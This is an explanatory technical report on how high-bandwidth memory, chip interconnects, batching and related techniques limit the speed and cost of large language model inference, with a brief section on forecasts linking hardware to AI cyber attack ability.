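# High-bandwidth memory, fast interconnects and forecasts of AI capability and cyber attack ability

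## What memory and interconnects do in an AI system

A large language model is a program that continues text using billions or trillions of learned numbers. For every piece of text it produces, a processor must fetch many of those numbers from memory and calculate with them. The processors are mostly graphics chips (GPUs) or custom chips such as Google's TPUs. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies them with data. It consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and connect to it through thousands of short wires. Interconnects carry data between processors.

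Memory and interconnects matter because calculating now takes little time and energy compared with moving data. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that arithmetic speed in NVIDIA's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which data arrives) grew 17-fold. The arithmetic figure is for 64-bit calculations, which AI hardly uses, so the comparison is a better guide to the direction of the trend than to the size of the gap. Fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip uses roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules of energy, compared with a few picojoules for one calculation, according to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

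### Parameters, tokens and bytes

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The list for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has about 160,000 tokens. Kimi K3 is a convenient example because Moonshot AI publishes the model's dimensions, while the makers of the leading closed models keep theirs secret.

The learned numbers are called parameters, or weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, most of them in large matrices spread over 93 layers. The model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers. Each layer multiplies that list by its matrices and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next, and software picks one.

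Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Each parameter used to process a token requires one addition and one multiplication, so running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because it adds a backward pass that computes how to adjust each parameter. Both figures are rules of thumb from the lecture slides *COS597A lec1*, and they exclude the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

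The memory a parameter takes up depends on its number format. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes, an 8-bit number 1 byte and a 4-bit number half a byte. Using fewer bits reduces the data to store and fetch, but rounds the numbers more coarsely. Developers can round a model's numbers after training, and Patel and Singh report that one such method reduces weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Activations, the intermediate results that pass between layers, are harder to round. In larger models, a few activations are about a hundred times larger than the rest, and a scale coarse enough to hold them loses the differences among the others. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes using rounded numbers during the later stages of training instead, and the model runs with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.

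### One request, from prompt to answer

When someone pastes a long document into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the model first processes the input, a phase called prefill. All the tokens go through the layers together, so the chip fetches each matrix from memory once and uses it on thousands of tokens. As a result, arithmetic usually limits the speed of prefill. *All About Transformer Inference*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates that any prompt longer than about 240 tokens is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy on Google's TPU v5e chip.

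Each layer also contains a step called attention, in which the model compares a token with all the tokens before it. To do this, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. These never change once computed, so the system stores them in what is called the KV cache.

Next, during decode, the model writes its answer one token per step. Each new token depends on the one before, so the steps of a single answer must run in order. At every step the chip fetches the weights again, reads the whole KV cache, and adds a key and value per layer to the cache. It does relatively little arithmetic with this data, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire text again for each new token.

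The size of the cache is twice the number of layers, times the number of key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention step), times the length of each head's list, times the bytes per number, times the tokens so far. How To Scale Your Model works this out for Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, 40 layers, 40 heads and lists of 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes about 0.8 megabytes per token, or 6.7 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens. The caches for four such texts take more memory than the model's weights, which take 26 gigabytes.

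Newer designs let several attention heads share one set of keys and values. By Patel and Singh's figures, Llama 3 70B needs 42.9 gigabytes of cache for a text of 128,000 tokens, in addition to 140 gigabytes for its weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, doesn't share keys and values this way and would need 618 gigabytes of cache for the same text, in addition to 350 gigabytes for its weights, although it never accepted texts nearly that long. The amount of memory a long text needs therefore depends partly on the model's design.

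Operators recover much of the wasted arithmetic by batching, which means running one decode step for many users together so that the chip fetches the weights only once for all of them. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, said in a blackboard lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Reiner Pope*) that the cost per token can be a thousand times higher without batching. Batching does not reduce reads of the KV cache, because each user has a separate cache that the chip must read in full.

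Kimi K3's prices follow this division of labour quite closely. Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Input costs $0.30 per million tokens if the servers still hold the KV cache from an earlier request and can skip the prefill. The fivefold gap between input and output prices is in the expected direction, but it doesn't measure the hardware, because prices reflect profit and strategy as well as cost.

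### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. Most of the largest models with published designs are instead mixture-of-experts models. In these, a layer holds many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component, the router, picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer, and the router selects 16.

This splits the size of a model into two numbers. Total parameters are all the parameters in the model, and active parameters are those it uses to process any one token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot AI's summary of the model. Its sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters, is about 27x. This is lower than the 56x ratio for experts alone because every token also passes through the attention matrices and two shared experts. By the 2-FLOP rule, Kimi K3 needs around 208 billion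 FLOP per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 5.6 trillion.

A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its experts in memory because the next token may need any of them. In a large batch, the tokens together use nearly all the experts at every step. The amount of arithmetic per token therefore depends on the number of active parameters, while the memory needed depends on the total number. Ma and Patterson describe this as a trade-off in which sparsity lets developers build much bigger models for a modest rise in training cost, but those models need extra memory and communication when people use them.

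The table compares three mixture-of-experts models with a dense one. The figures for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Those for Kimi K3's predecessor come from the Kimi Team's report *Kimi K2* (2025). The sparsity and byte figures are calculated from the published counts and exclude the KV cache.

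| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Sparsity | Weights at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1x (dense) | 0.14 TB | 0.07 TB | 0.035 TB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18x | 1.34 TB | 0.67 TB | 0.34 TB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31x | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27x | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

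To gauge the benefit of the extra parameters, Pope used an older study of mixture-of-experts models, in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters did as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion. The expert layers therefore needed up to 64 times the parameters to match the quality of a dense model less than four times as large. That is inefficient if memory is scarce, but with plenty of memory and enough users to fill large batches, Pope advised adding more experts. Expert designs have improved since that study, so the benefit from the extra parameters may well be greater today.

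### Many chips working as one

Each GPU in NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin generation has 288 gigabytes of HBM. Five of them could just hold Kimi K3's weights at 4 bits, with almost no room left for KV caches. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips. The additional chips provide room for caches and increase speed, since all the chips fetch their shares of the weights simultaneously.

Those chips have to exchange results constantly, and they do so over two kinds of network. A scale-up network links a group of chips so fast that they can work on one model almost as a single machine. In current NVIDIA systems, that group is a rack of 72 GPUs. A scale-out network joins many of these groups into a cluster, which NVIDIA says can reach hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Pope puts scale-out bandwidth at about an eighth of scale-up bandwidth. During decode, messages are small and frequent, and Ma and Patterson argue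 that the delay before a message arrives then matters more than bandwidth.

AI systems commonly divide work among chips in four ways, which place very different demands on the links between them. In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold a slice of the same matrix and combine their partial results at every layer. How To Scale Your Model finds that communication becomes the bottleneck at around 8 to 16 chips for the simplest version. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, so any chip may need to send tokens to any other twice per layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers, and a token's data moves to the next group only after that run is finished. In data parallelism, each group holds a copy of the whole model and works on different data, and during training the groups must combine their updates to the model.

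Expert parallelism places the heaviest demands on the interconnect in today's models. If a layer's experts are split between two racks, about half the traffic has to leave the rack over the slow network, and the fast links sit idle until it arrives. Pipeline and data parallelism are much easier to run across racks. According to Pope, the cost of computing limits a model's active parameters, and the size of the scale-up system limits its total parameters. A pipeline can loosen the second limit by spreading the model's layers over several racks, but this takes considerable engineering work.

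### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

A model uses this hardware at three stages. The first is pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Kimi K2's pretraining covered 15.5 trillion tokens, which by the 6-FLOP rule means about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. The chips process all the tokens of a text together, as in prefill, so arithmetic tends to be the constraint. Pretraining still takes a lot of memory, because the chips must keep activations for the backward pass and running averages that guide each update. For a 13-billion-parameter model, *How To Scale Your Model* puts the activations at around 2.5 terabytes, about a hundred times what the weights occupy when the model is in use.

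Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. For *Kimi K2*, the tasks took place in both real and synthetic environments. The model writes its attempts token by token, so all the memory limits of decode also apply during this training.

Inference is the use of the finished model. Decode now makes up a larger share of inference too, because reasoning models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

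### From memory to cyber attack

Some AI forecasters link this hardware to cyber attack ability. They argue that better memory and interconnects let developers run larger models, and run any given model faster and at lower cost. Models are more capable when they are larger or reason for longer, and more capable models are better at many tasks, including breaking into computer systems.

A model's size in bytes is its parameter count multiplied by the number of bytes per parameter, and each decode step takes at least as long as the system needs to read those bytes from memory. How To Scale Your Model estimates that real systems often come within 1.5 times this minimum when batches are small and the chips exchange little data. For the leading closed models, the calculation gives only an estimate because their parameter counts are not public. Even for GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI has never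 confirmed the figure of 1.8 trillion parameters that Patel and Singh list.

The claim that hardware made models more capable is also an estimate, and it is harder to check. Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Pope that models had barely grown beyond GPT-4's size for three years because developers were waiting for racks with enough memory. Pope called larger scale-up systems "a huge unlock", but pointed out that Google had had them for a long time, and could not say how much of the strength of Google's Gemini models came from higher sparsity, better design or better data. The effect of hardware is also hard to separate out in Moonshot AI's account of its own models. The company credits changes in architecture, training and data with making Kimi K3 about 2.5 times more efficient than Kimi K2 at turning computing into ability. One of those changes was a larger and sparser set of experts, which is only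 practical with enough memory to hold them. Progress also doesn't always need a bigger model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the successor from November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as Kimi K3.

Forecasts of cyber attack ability start from tests of existing models, in which testers assign security tasks and record which ones the models complete. Any claim about models that do not exist yet is a forecast, and when they appear depends on whether chips arrive on schedule and whether developers use the new memory for larger models. Success in a test also may not carry over to a network whose owners are defending it.

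## How high-bandwidth memory works and sets the speed of output

A chip has to read the model's weights and KV cache at every decode step, so its memory design largely determines how fast the model can generate output. HBM is fast because it moves data over thousands of wires at once, each running at a moderate speed.

According to figures from Ma and Patterson, a module of DDR5, the memory in ordinary servers, has 64 data wires, and a stack of HBM4 has 2,048. Each wire can send 6.4 gigabits per second in both, so the module delivers 51 gigabytes per second in total and the stack delivers 1,638.

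### Inside a stack

Both kinds of memory use DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. To make HBM, manufacturers thin the DRAM chips, or dies, and stack them, usually 8 or 12 high. A base die underneath holds control circuits and the connections to the processor. Vertical wires called through-silicon vias carry data and power through the dies. These wires take up a lot of room. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that one of SK hynix's DDR4 chips stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while its HBM3 stores 0.16.

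An HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, too many for a circuit board. Manufacturers therefore mount the stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, a layer of silicon or organic material with much finer wiring. The wires have to be short to save time and energy, so every stack has to sit along the processor's edge. Patel and colleagues note that only two of the four edges are free for memory, because the other two carry connections out of the package.

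Because there is little room for memory stacks along the processor's edge, designers add layers to each stack. Adding a stack increases both capacity and bandwidth, but adding layers increases only capacity, because the number of data pins at the bottom of the stack stays the same.

### From pins to terabytes per second

A stack's bandwidth is the number of data pins times the data rate per pin. Manufacturers quote that rate in bits per second, so dividing by eight gives bytes per second.

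NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has eight HBM4 stacks with 2,048 pins each, and its published bandwidth has risen more than once. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) reports that NVIDIA first announced 13 TB/s, with each pin running at 6.4 gigabits per second, and by September 2025 had moved to 20.5 TB/s, with each pin at 10 gigabits per second. A later specification table reproduced by Wccftech lists 22 TB/s, which is 2.75 TB/s per stack, or about 10.75 gigabits per second per pin.

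Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported in October that NVIDIA had quietly lowered the memory bandwidth on Vera Rubin's specification sheet. PCWPlus.hu's *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* gives the final figure as 19.2 TB/s per GPU, with no change to computing speed or to the 20.7 terabytes of HBM in a 72-GPU rack. HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026) gives a consistent figure of 38.5 TB/s for a board with two GPUs. Each stack now supplies 2.4 TB/s, and each pin about 9.4 gigabits per second.

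The cut is about 13 per cent, so any forecast that used 22 TB/s is too high by that much for work that depends on bandwidth. The version of Rubin sold in eight-GPU servers lost more. PCWPlus.hu reports that it now has about 16 TB/s of bandwidth and 250 gigabytes of memory per GPU.

### Generations, and the time to read a full stack

Dividing a stack's capacity by its bandwidth gives the time needed to read everything in it once. If a chip's memory is full and the model reads all of it at every step, each step takes at least that long.

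HBM4's speed and capacity differ between the standard and the products on sale. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, specifies 8 gigabits per second per pin and up to 64 gigabytes per stack. Samsung (2026) ships stacks that hold less, up to 36 gigabytes, but run faster, at a steady 11.7 gigabits per second per pin. Its headline figure of 3.3 TB/s requires 13 gigabits per second per pin, which Samsung describes as the upper limit. At the steady rate, the formula gives 3.0 TB/s. Micron's 36-gigabyte stack delivers more than 2.8 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026). Both makers therefore rate their memory for higher speeds than Rubin uses.

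Samsung and SK hynix have made samples of HBM4E, the next generation. Samsung (2026) lists a capacity of 48 gigabytes, a stable speed of 14 gigabits per second per pin and a bandwidth of up to 3.6 TB/s. It also mentions 16 gigabits per second, but that speed would give 4.1 TB/s, so the 3.6 TB/s must refer to the stable speed. SK hynix's samples have the same capacity and also reach up to 16 gigabits per second, according to The Next Web's *SK Hynix ships first 12-layer HBM4E samples to AI customers*.

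For the older generations, the table uses Ma and Patterson's figures for HBM3. The HBM3E row combines Samsung's top pin speed with the 12-layer capacity from a Siemens design guide (2026). The pin formula gives the bandwidths, from which the read times are calculated.

| Stack | Pins | Gigabits per second per pin | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3, largest | 1,024 | 6.4 | 24 GB | 0.82 TB/s | 29 ms |
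| HBM3E, 12 layers | 1,024 | 9.6 | 36 GB | 1.23 TB/s | 29 ms |
| HBM4, largest in the standard | 2,048 | 8 | 64 GB | 2.05 TB/s | 31 ms |
| HBM4, fastest steady rate on sale | 2,048 | 11.7 | 36 GB | 3.0 TB/s | 12 ms |
| HBM4, as Rubin runs it | 2,048 | 9.4 | 36 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 15 ms |
| HBM4E, samples | 2,048 | 14 | 48 GB | 3.6 TB/s | 13 ms |

From HBM3 to HBM3E, capacity and bandwidth rose by similar proportions, so the time needed to read a full stack did not improve. HBM4 doubled the number of pins and cut the read time by half or more, as long as stacks stay at 36 gigabytes. If manufacturers build stacks with all 16 layers the standard allows and don't raise the pin speed, the whole gain disappears.

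The time needed to read a whole GPU's memory has also risen, from 24 milliseconds for the 80 gigabytes on NVIDIA's H100 (2022) to 36 milliseconds for the 288 gigabytes on the GB300 (2025), which reads at 8 TB/s. A GB300 with full memory can therefore take at most 28 decode steps per second, compared with 42 for a full H100 and 67 for a full Rubin. For any given model, the GB300 is still faster than the H100, because it reads the same bytes in less than half the time.

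### Why decode waits for memory

Whether memory or arithmetic limits speed depends on how many operations the chip performs on each byte it reads. *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026), a set of equations for predicting how fast AI systems run, estimates the time for a step as the number of operations divided by the chip's operations per second, or the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth, whichever is longer.

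An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, or about 295 operations for every byte read. During decode for a single user, it reads two bytes for each 16-bit parameter and does two operations with them, which is only one operation per byte. Its arithmetic units could do nearly 300 times as much in the same time.

A dense model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each has 70 gigabytes of weights. When it serves a single user with a short text, an H100 needs 20.9 milliseconds to read the weights for each token but only 0.14 milliseconds to do the 140 billion operations. The time spent reading limits output to at most 48 tokens per second. At Rubin's original bandwidth of 22 TB/s, the read would take 3.2 milliseconds, which allows 314 tokens per second. At 19.2 TB/s, it would take 3.6 milliseconds, which allows 274. If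 a reasoning model of this size wrote 10,000 tokens before answering, its user would wait three and a half minutes on the H100 and 36 seconds on Rubin at 19.2 TB/s. Real systems would be slower because they also have to read the KV cache and lose some time to overheads.

Janapa Reddi calculated the effect of improving one aspect of a chip at a time. For Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, running decode on NVIDIA's older A100 chip, 10 per cent more bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8 per cent. Ten per cent more arithmetic speed made no difference, because the calculation counts only the longer of the times spent reading and calculating. On a real chip, the two don't overlap perfectly, so faster arithmetic might help a little. The framework's results came within 7 per cent of a set of published benchmark results, which is good support for the general method but doesn't test this comparison.

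The framework's default settings are also based on published benchmarks. They assume that decode uses less than 10 per cent of a chip's peak arithmetic, compared with 30 to 45 per cent in large-scale training. In *FengHuang*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft calculated that the Chinese model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill.

Ma and Patterson, two Google engineers, published a review in January 2026 that contains no new experiments. It identifies the resource that each main trend in language models strains most. It lists memory bandwidth as a main bottleneck for mixture-of-experts models, reasoning models and long texts. The exception is diffusion, a method that generates all the tokens together and refines them over several rounds, which mostly needs more arithmetic. Ma and Patterson also argue that chip designers have taken the wrong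 approach for decode by building large dies full of arithmetic units. Li and colleagues' figures are consistent with that argument. Arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold between NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 and its GB200. Over roughly the same period, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, the arithmetic per token fell about tenfold relative to the memory a model occupies.

### Sharing the weights among many users

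Batching shares the cost of reading the weights among users, but each user's KV cache still adds to the time for a step. In Janapa Reddi's equations, that time is:

time per step = (bytes of weights + users × bytes of KV cache per user) ÷ bandwidth

Each step produces one token per user, so the chip time per token is the step's duration divided by the number of users. As more users join, only the part of that time spent reading the weights shrinks.

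Suppose the 70-gigabyte model runs on one Rubin GPU and every user has a text of 8,000 tokens. With a cache like that of Llama 3 70B, each text takes about 2.7 gigabytes, so the GPU's 288 gigabytes of memory have room for the model and 80 users. Relative cost here means chip time per token.

| Users | Bytes read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Relative cost per token |
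|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 GB | 3.8 ms | 264 | 264 | 100% |
| 8 | 92 GB | 4.8 ms | 210 | 1,680 | 16% |
| 32 | 156 GB | 8.1 ms | 123 | 3,930 | 7% |
| 80 | 286 GB | 14.9 ms | 67 | 5,370 | 5% |

Serving eight users at once instead of one cuts the cost per token by 84 per cent and slows each user by only a fifth. Adding more users after that saves much less, because KV caches come to make up most of the bytes the chip reads, reaching three quarters with 80 users.

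Long texts make batching far less useful. At 128,000 tokens, each user's cache takes 42.9 gigabytes, so only five users' caches fit in memory, and total output is about 340 tokens per second. Each token then costs about 16 times as much as it does in a batch of 80 short texts. AI agents that work through large collections of code or documents have this problem.

If the caches are small enough, a batch can grow until arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits the speed of output. For a dense model with 16-bit weights on H100s, that takes about 295 users. A mixture-of-experts model needs more, in proportion to its sparsity, because each token uses only a fraction of the weights that the chips read. DeepSeek R1, with a sparsity of 18x, needs over 5,000. Only a busy service has that many requests running at once on one group of chips.

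### Speed against cost

Operators can therefore offer the same model at different speeds and charge more for faster output. In the example, a user served alone gets tokens four times as fast as each of 80 users sharing the chip, but each token costs 20 times as much. To generate tokens faster than one chip allows, an operator has to spread the model's weights over several chips.

Ege Erdil's 2025 paper *Inference Economics of Language Models* presents a theoretical model of this trade-off. It includes the limits set by arithmetic, memory bandwidth, and the bandwidth and delay of the links between chips. For each cost per token, it searches over batch sizes and ways of dividing a language model among chips to find the highest speed for a single user. This produces a curve for each language model on which higher speed always means a higher cost per token.

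The links between chips limit how much speed an operator can gain by adding more of them. If 100 Rubin GPUs shared the 70-gigabyte model, each could read its part in under 40 microseconds. But the chips would still have to exchange results in every layer, and those delays do not shrink as the number of chips grows. Estimates of output speed based on memory bandwidth alone therefore become less reliable as more chips share the work.

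When two services offer the same model at different speeds, the faster one may be running smaller batches and charging more, so the difference may be weak evidence about their hardware.

### How much bandwidth the world has

Memory bandwidth also gives a rough measure of the total AI output the world's chips can produce. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, equal to that of about 21 million H100s, and that this total is growing 4.1-fold per year.

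Epoch AI made the estimate by multiplying the number of chips shipped each quarter by each chip's bandwidth, for five designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei). NVIDIA's Hopper generation was the hardest to estimate because the company reports H100 and H200 sales together, and the H200 has more and faster memory. Epoch AI modelled the shift from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve and fitted it to six pieces of public information, including a statement by NVIDIA's chief executive about total sales. Allowing for chips sold in several versions, it estimates that total bandwidth is between 68 and 75 million TB/s and is growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold per year.

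That narrow range covers only some of the uncertainty. The series counts chips when they ship, but some may sit unused for months until a data centre is ready, or never run, and others may already have worn out. The bandwidth figures for Huawei's chips and Amazon's Trainium are also estimates.

Most of the growth in total bandwidth comes from the number of chips. Bandwidth per GPU rose 5.7-fold from the H100 to Rubin in about four years, or roughly 1.5-fold per year, so the total can grow 4.1-fold only if the number of chips also rises steeply. More chips let operators serve more users and run more agents in parallel, but the speed of a single answer depends mainly on bandwidth per chip and on the links between chips.

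### Reading fewer bytes

An operator can also speed up decode without better memory by reducing the amount of data the chips have to read. If reading weights takes up nearly all of a step, storing them at 4 bits instead of 16 makes a model write nearly four times as fast. Developers have already used up much of this gain. Going from Kimi K3's 4-bit weights to 2 bits would at best double the speed, and would round the weights much more coarsely.

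Removing parameters from a trained model by setting them to zero reduces the storage it needs, but current GPUs run the model no faster if the zeros are scattered at random. The GPUs can run it faster if the zeros follow a regular pattern of two in every four weights, and Janapa Reddi puts that gain at a factor of two.

Smaller KV caches help most in large batches. DeepSeek's models use multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Li and colleagues report that this shrinks the cache up to tenfold compared with the original form of attention. In the earlier example, a tenfold cut would speed up output for a lone user by only 3 per cent. With 80 users, it would reduce the bytes per step from 286 to 92 gigabytes and triple everyone's output speed. Llama's attention heads already share keys and values, so its saving would be smaller than tenfold.

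Better memory management has a similar effect. Older software reserved enough memory for the longest text a user might send, which wasted about half of the cache space. Newer software allocates memory in small pages as a text grows. This lets a chip serve up to twice as many users at once, but it doesn't make any single step faster.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses otherwise idle arithmetic units to get several tokens from one reading of the large model's weights. A small draft model first writes a few tokens ahead, which takes little time because it has few weights to read. The large model then checks all of them in a single step, much as it would process a short prompt. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one of its own. The acceptance rule uses both models' probabilities so that the output follows the same distribution as if the large model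 had written everything itself.

The gain depends on how often the draft is right. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, and the draft model writes *k* tokens at a time, a formula that Leviathan and colleagues derived in 2023 gives the average number of tokens per step:

(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

With four drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens on average. If the draft model is a twentieth of the large model's size, drafting the four tokens adds about a fifth to the time, so output is about 2.8 times as fast. At an acceptance rate of 50 per cent, it is 1.6 times as fast. Drafts tend to be right more often in predictable text, such as routine code, than in text with many plausible continuations.

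The method helps less where batching already works well, because checking drafts takes arithmetic capacity that a very large batch would use anyway. Mixture-of-experts models also have a problem in small batches, because the drafted tokens may need different experts, and the chip then has to read more weights to check them than it would for one token.

### Separate chips for prefill

Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they share a chip. Processing a long prompt delays everyone waiting for their next token and leaves HBM nearly idle. Many operators therefore run the two phases on different servers and send the KV cache from the prefill server to the decode server.

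In September 2025 NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill only. It was to have 60 per cent of the standard Rubin's 4-bit computing speed, but only 2 TB/s of bandwidth. Instead of HBM, it would use 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory in gaming graphics cards. Patel and colleagues estimated in *Another Giant Leap* that this would make the memory on each chip five times cheaper. Such a chip would let operators keep their HBM for work that needs it, such as decode, but it wouldn't make decode faster.

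NVIDIA appears to have dropped the idea within six months. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported that the chip was missing from the company's March presentation. Company representatives told journalists who asked about it that NVIDIA was concentrating on chips that speed up decode, according to ServeTheHome, though NVIDIA never formally cancelled the CPX. Chips designed for prefill may also suit future models less well. Li and colleagues found that as models become sparser, prefill itself starts to be limited by bandwidth, because a prompt's tokens are spread over more experts, so the chip does less work with each weight it reads.

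### Keeping weights on the processor

The Groq 3 LPU, the decode chip that replaced the CPX, stores data in SRAM, a much faster kind of memory built into the processor. NVIDIA lists 150 TB/s of bandwidth per chip, nearly eight times that of a Rubin GPU. The chip holds only 500 megabytes, so it can read its entire memory in 3.3 microseconds, compared with 15 milliseconds for Rubin. It has about a twenty-fifth of a Rubin GPU's computing speed, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*.

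Groq chips could read all the weights of the 70-gigabyte model in less than half a millisecond per token, even if they worked one after another. But the model would fill 140 chips. A rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes, less than half as much as one Rubin GPU. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights would need about 2,800 Groq chips in 11 racks, or five Rubin GPUs.

Ma and Patterson had argued in January that chips with SRAM alone were not enough. Groq, which first developed these chips, and Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, both started without DRAM but had to add external memory because language models soon outgrew the space on their chips. NVIDIA's design is a compromise largely in line with Ma and Patterson's argument. The Groq rack stands next to a rack of Rubin GPUs and takes over part of each decode step, including the expert layers, according to NVIDIA's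 description as reposted by SemiWiki. NVIDIA promises that the combination will produce up to 35 times as many tokens per second per megawatt. The comparison is with Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, according to HotHardware, so the figure includes the gain from Rubin itself.

### Changing the memory itself

Engineers are also redesigning the memory stack. NVIDIA offers a custom base die, called NVHBM, to companies that design their own AI chips. It moves the memory controller from the processor into the stack and, by NVIDIA's figures, gives up to 30 per cent more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E. Ma and Patterson describe going further by putting some of the computing into the base die, which leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power needed to move data by a factor of two to three. Stacking memory directly on a processor, with a wider connection between them, could also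 raise bandwidth, but the processor would be harder to cool and might have to run more slowly. That may be acceptable for decode, which doesn't fully use the arithmetic units.

High-bandwidth flash, another of Ma and Patterson's proposals, stacks the kind of memory used in solid-state drives. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as HBM, with a similar bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. Reading a full stack would take 0.3 seconds, which is much too slow if the model needs all of it for every token. Flash also wears out with repeated writing, so it can't hold a KV cache that grows at each step. It would suit very sparse models with few users at a time, because each step reads only a small part of the weights.

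Li and colleagues propose a large pool of cheaper memory that several GPUs share. Hardware fetches each set of weights from the pool into local HBM just before the GPU needs it. In their simulations, four GPUs with such a pool performed about as well as a standard server with eight H200s. The result depends on a connection to the pool that is nearly as fast as HBM, and nobody had built one when they published the design.

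## How fast links join chips into one machine

When several chips share a model, they have to exchange data in every layer to finish a decode step. Sending that data over the links adds time to each token, on top of the time the chips spend reading memory.

### What crosses the links in one decode step

DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers and represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which take up 14.3 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Tensor parallelism splits matrices across chips, so each chip computes only part of each sum. The chips then have to add their results together, usually twice per layer, once after attention and once after the block that follows it. NVIDIA's switches can do this addition, so each GPU sends its numbers once and receives the total.

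In expert parallelism, each chip runs attention for its own users. The router then picks eight of the layer's 256 experts for each token, and the chip sends a copy of the token's list of numbers to every chip that holds one of those eight. Those chips run the experts and send back the results, which the original chip combines. This also takes two exchanges per layer.

The two methods produce very different amounts of traffic. Suppose 32 chips generate text for 4,096 users at once. In tensor parallelism, all the chips work on every token, so each chip sends 4,096 lists at each exchange, or 59 megabytes. In expert parallelism, each chip handles 128 users and sends eight copies of each token's list, or 15 megabytes. Doubling the number of chips would halve the traffic per chip in expert parallelism but not in tensor parallelism. This is one reason operators keep tensor parallelism to small groups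 of chips and spread experts over large ones.

### Delay per layer, times the number of layers

Each exchange takes a fixed delay, which passes before any data arrives, plus the time to transfer the data. The total for one decode step is:

time added per step = layers × exchanges per layer × (fixed delay + bytes sent ÷ bandwidth)

*Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) gives communication times for DeepSeek R1 on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, with 128 users per GPU. One exchange of data between GPUs takes 17.65 microseconds over NVLink, NVIDIA's scale-up link, and 151.8 microseconds over InfiniBand, a common network between servers. Each token needs two exchanges in each of 61 layers, which take a total of 2.2 milliseconds over NVLink and 18.5 milliseconds over InfiniBand. The exchanges alone would limit each user to about 460 tokens per second over NVLink and 54 over InfiniBand. Software can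 hide some of this time by computing for half of the users while the other half's data is in transit.

Bandwidth accounts for nearly all of the difference. Sending 14.7 megabytes takes 16 microseconds at NVLink's 900 GB/s and 147 microseconds at InfiniBand's 100 GB/s. (NVIDIA usually adds the two directions of a link together, so its specifications list 1.8 TB/s for the same NVLink connection.)

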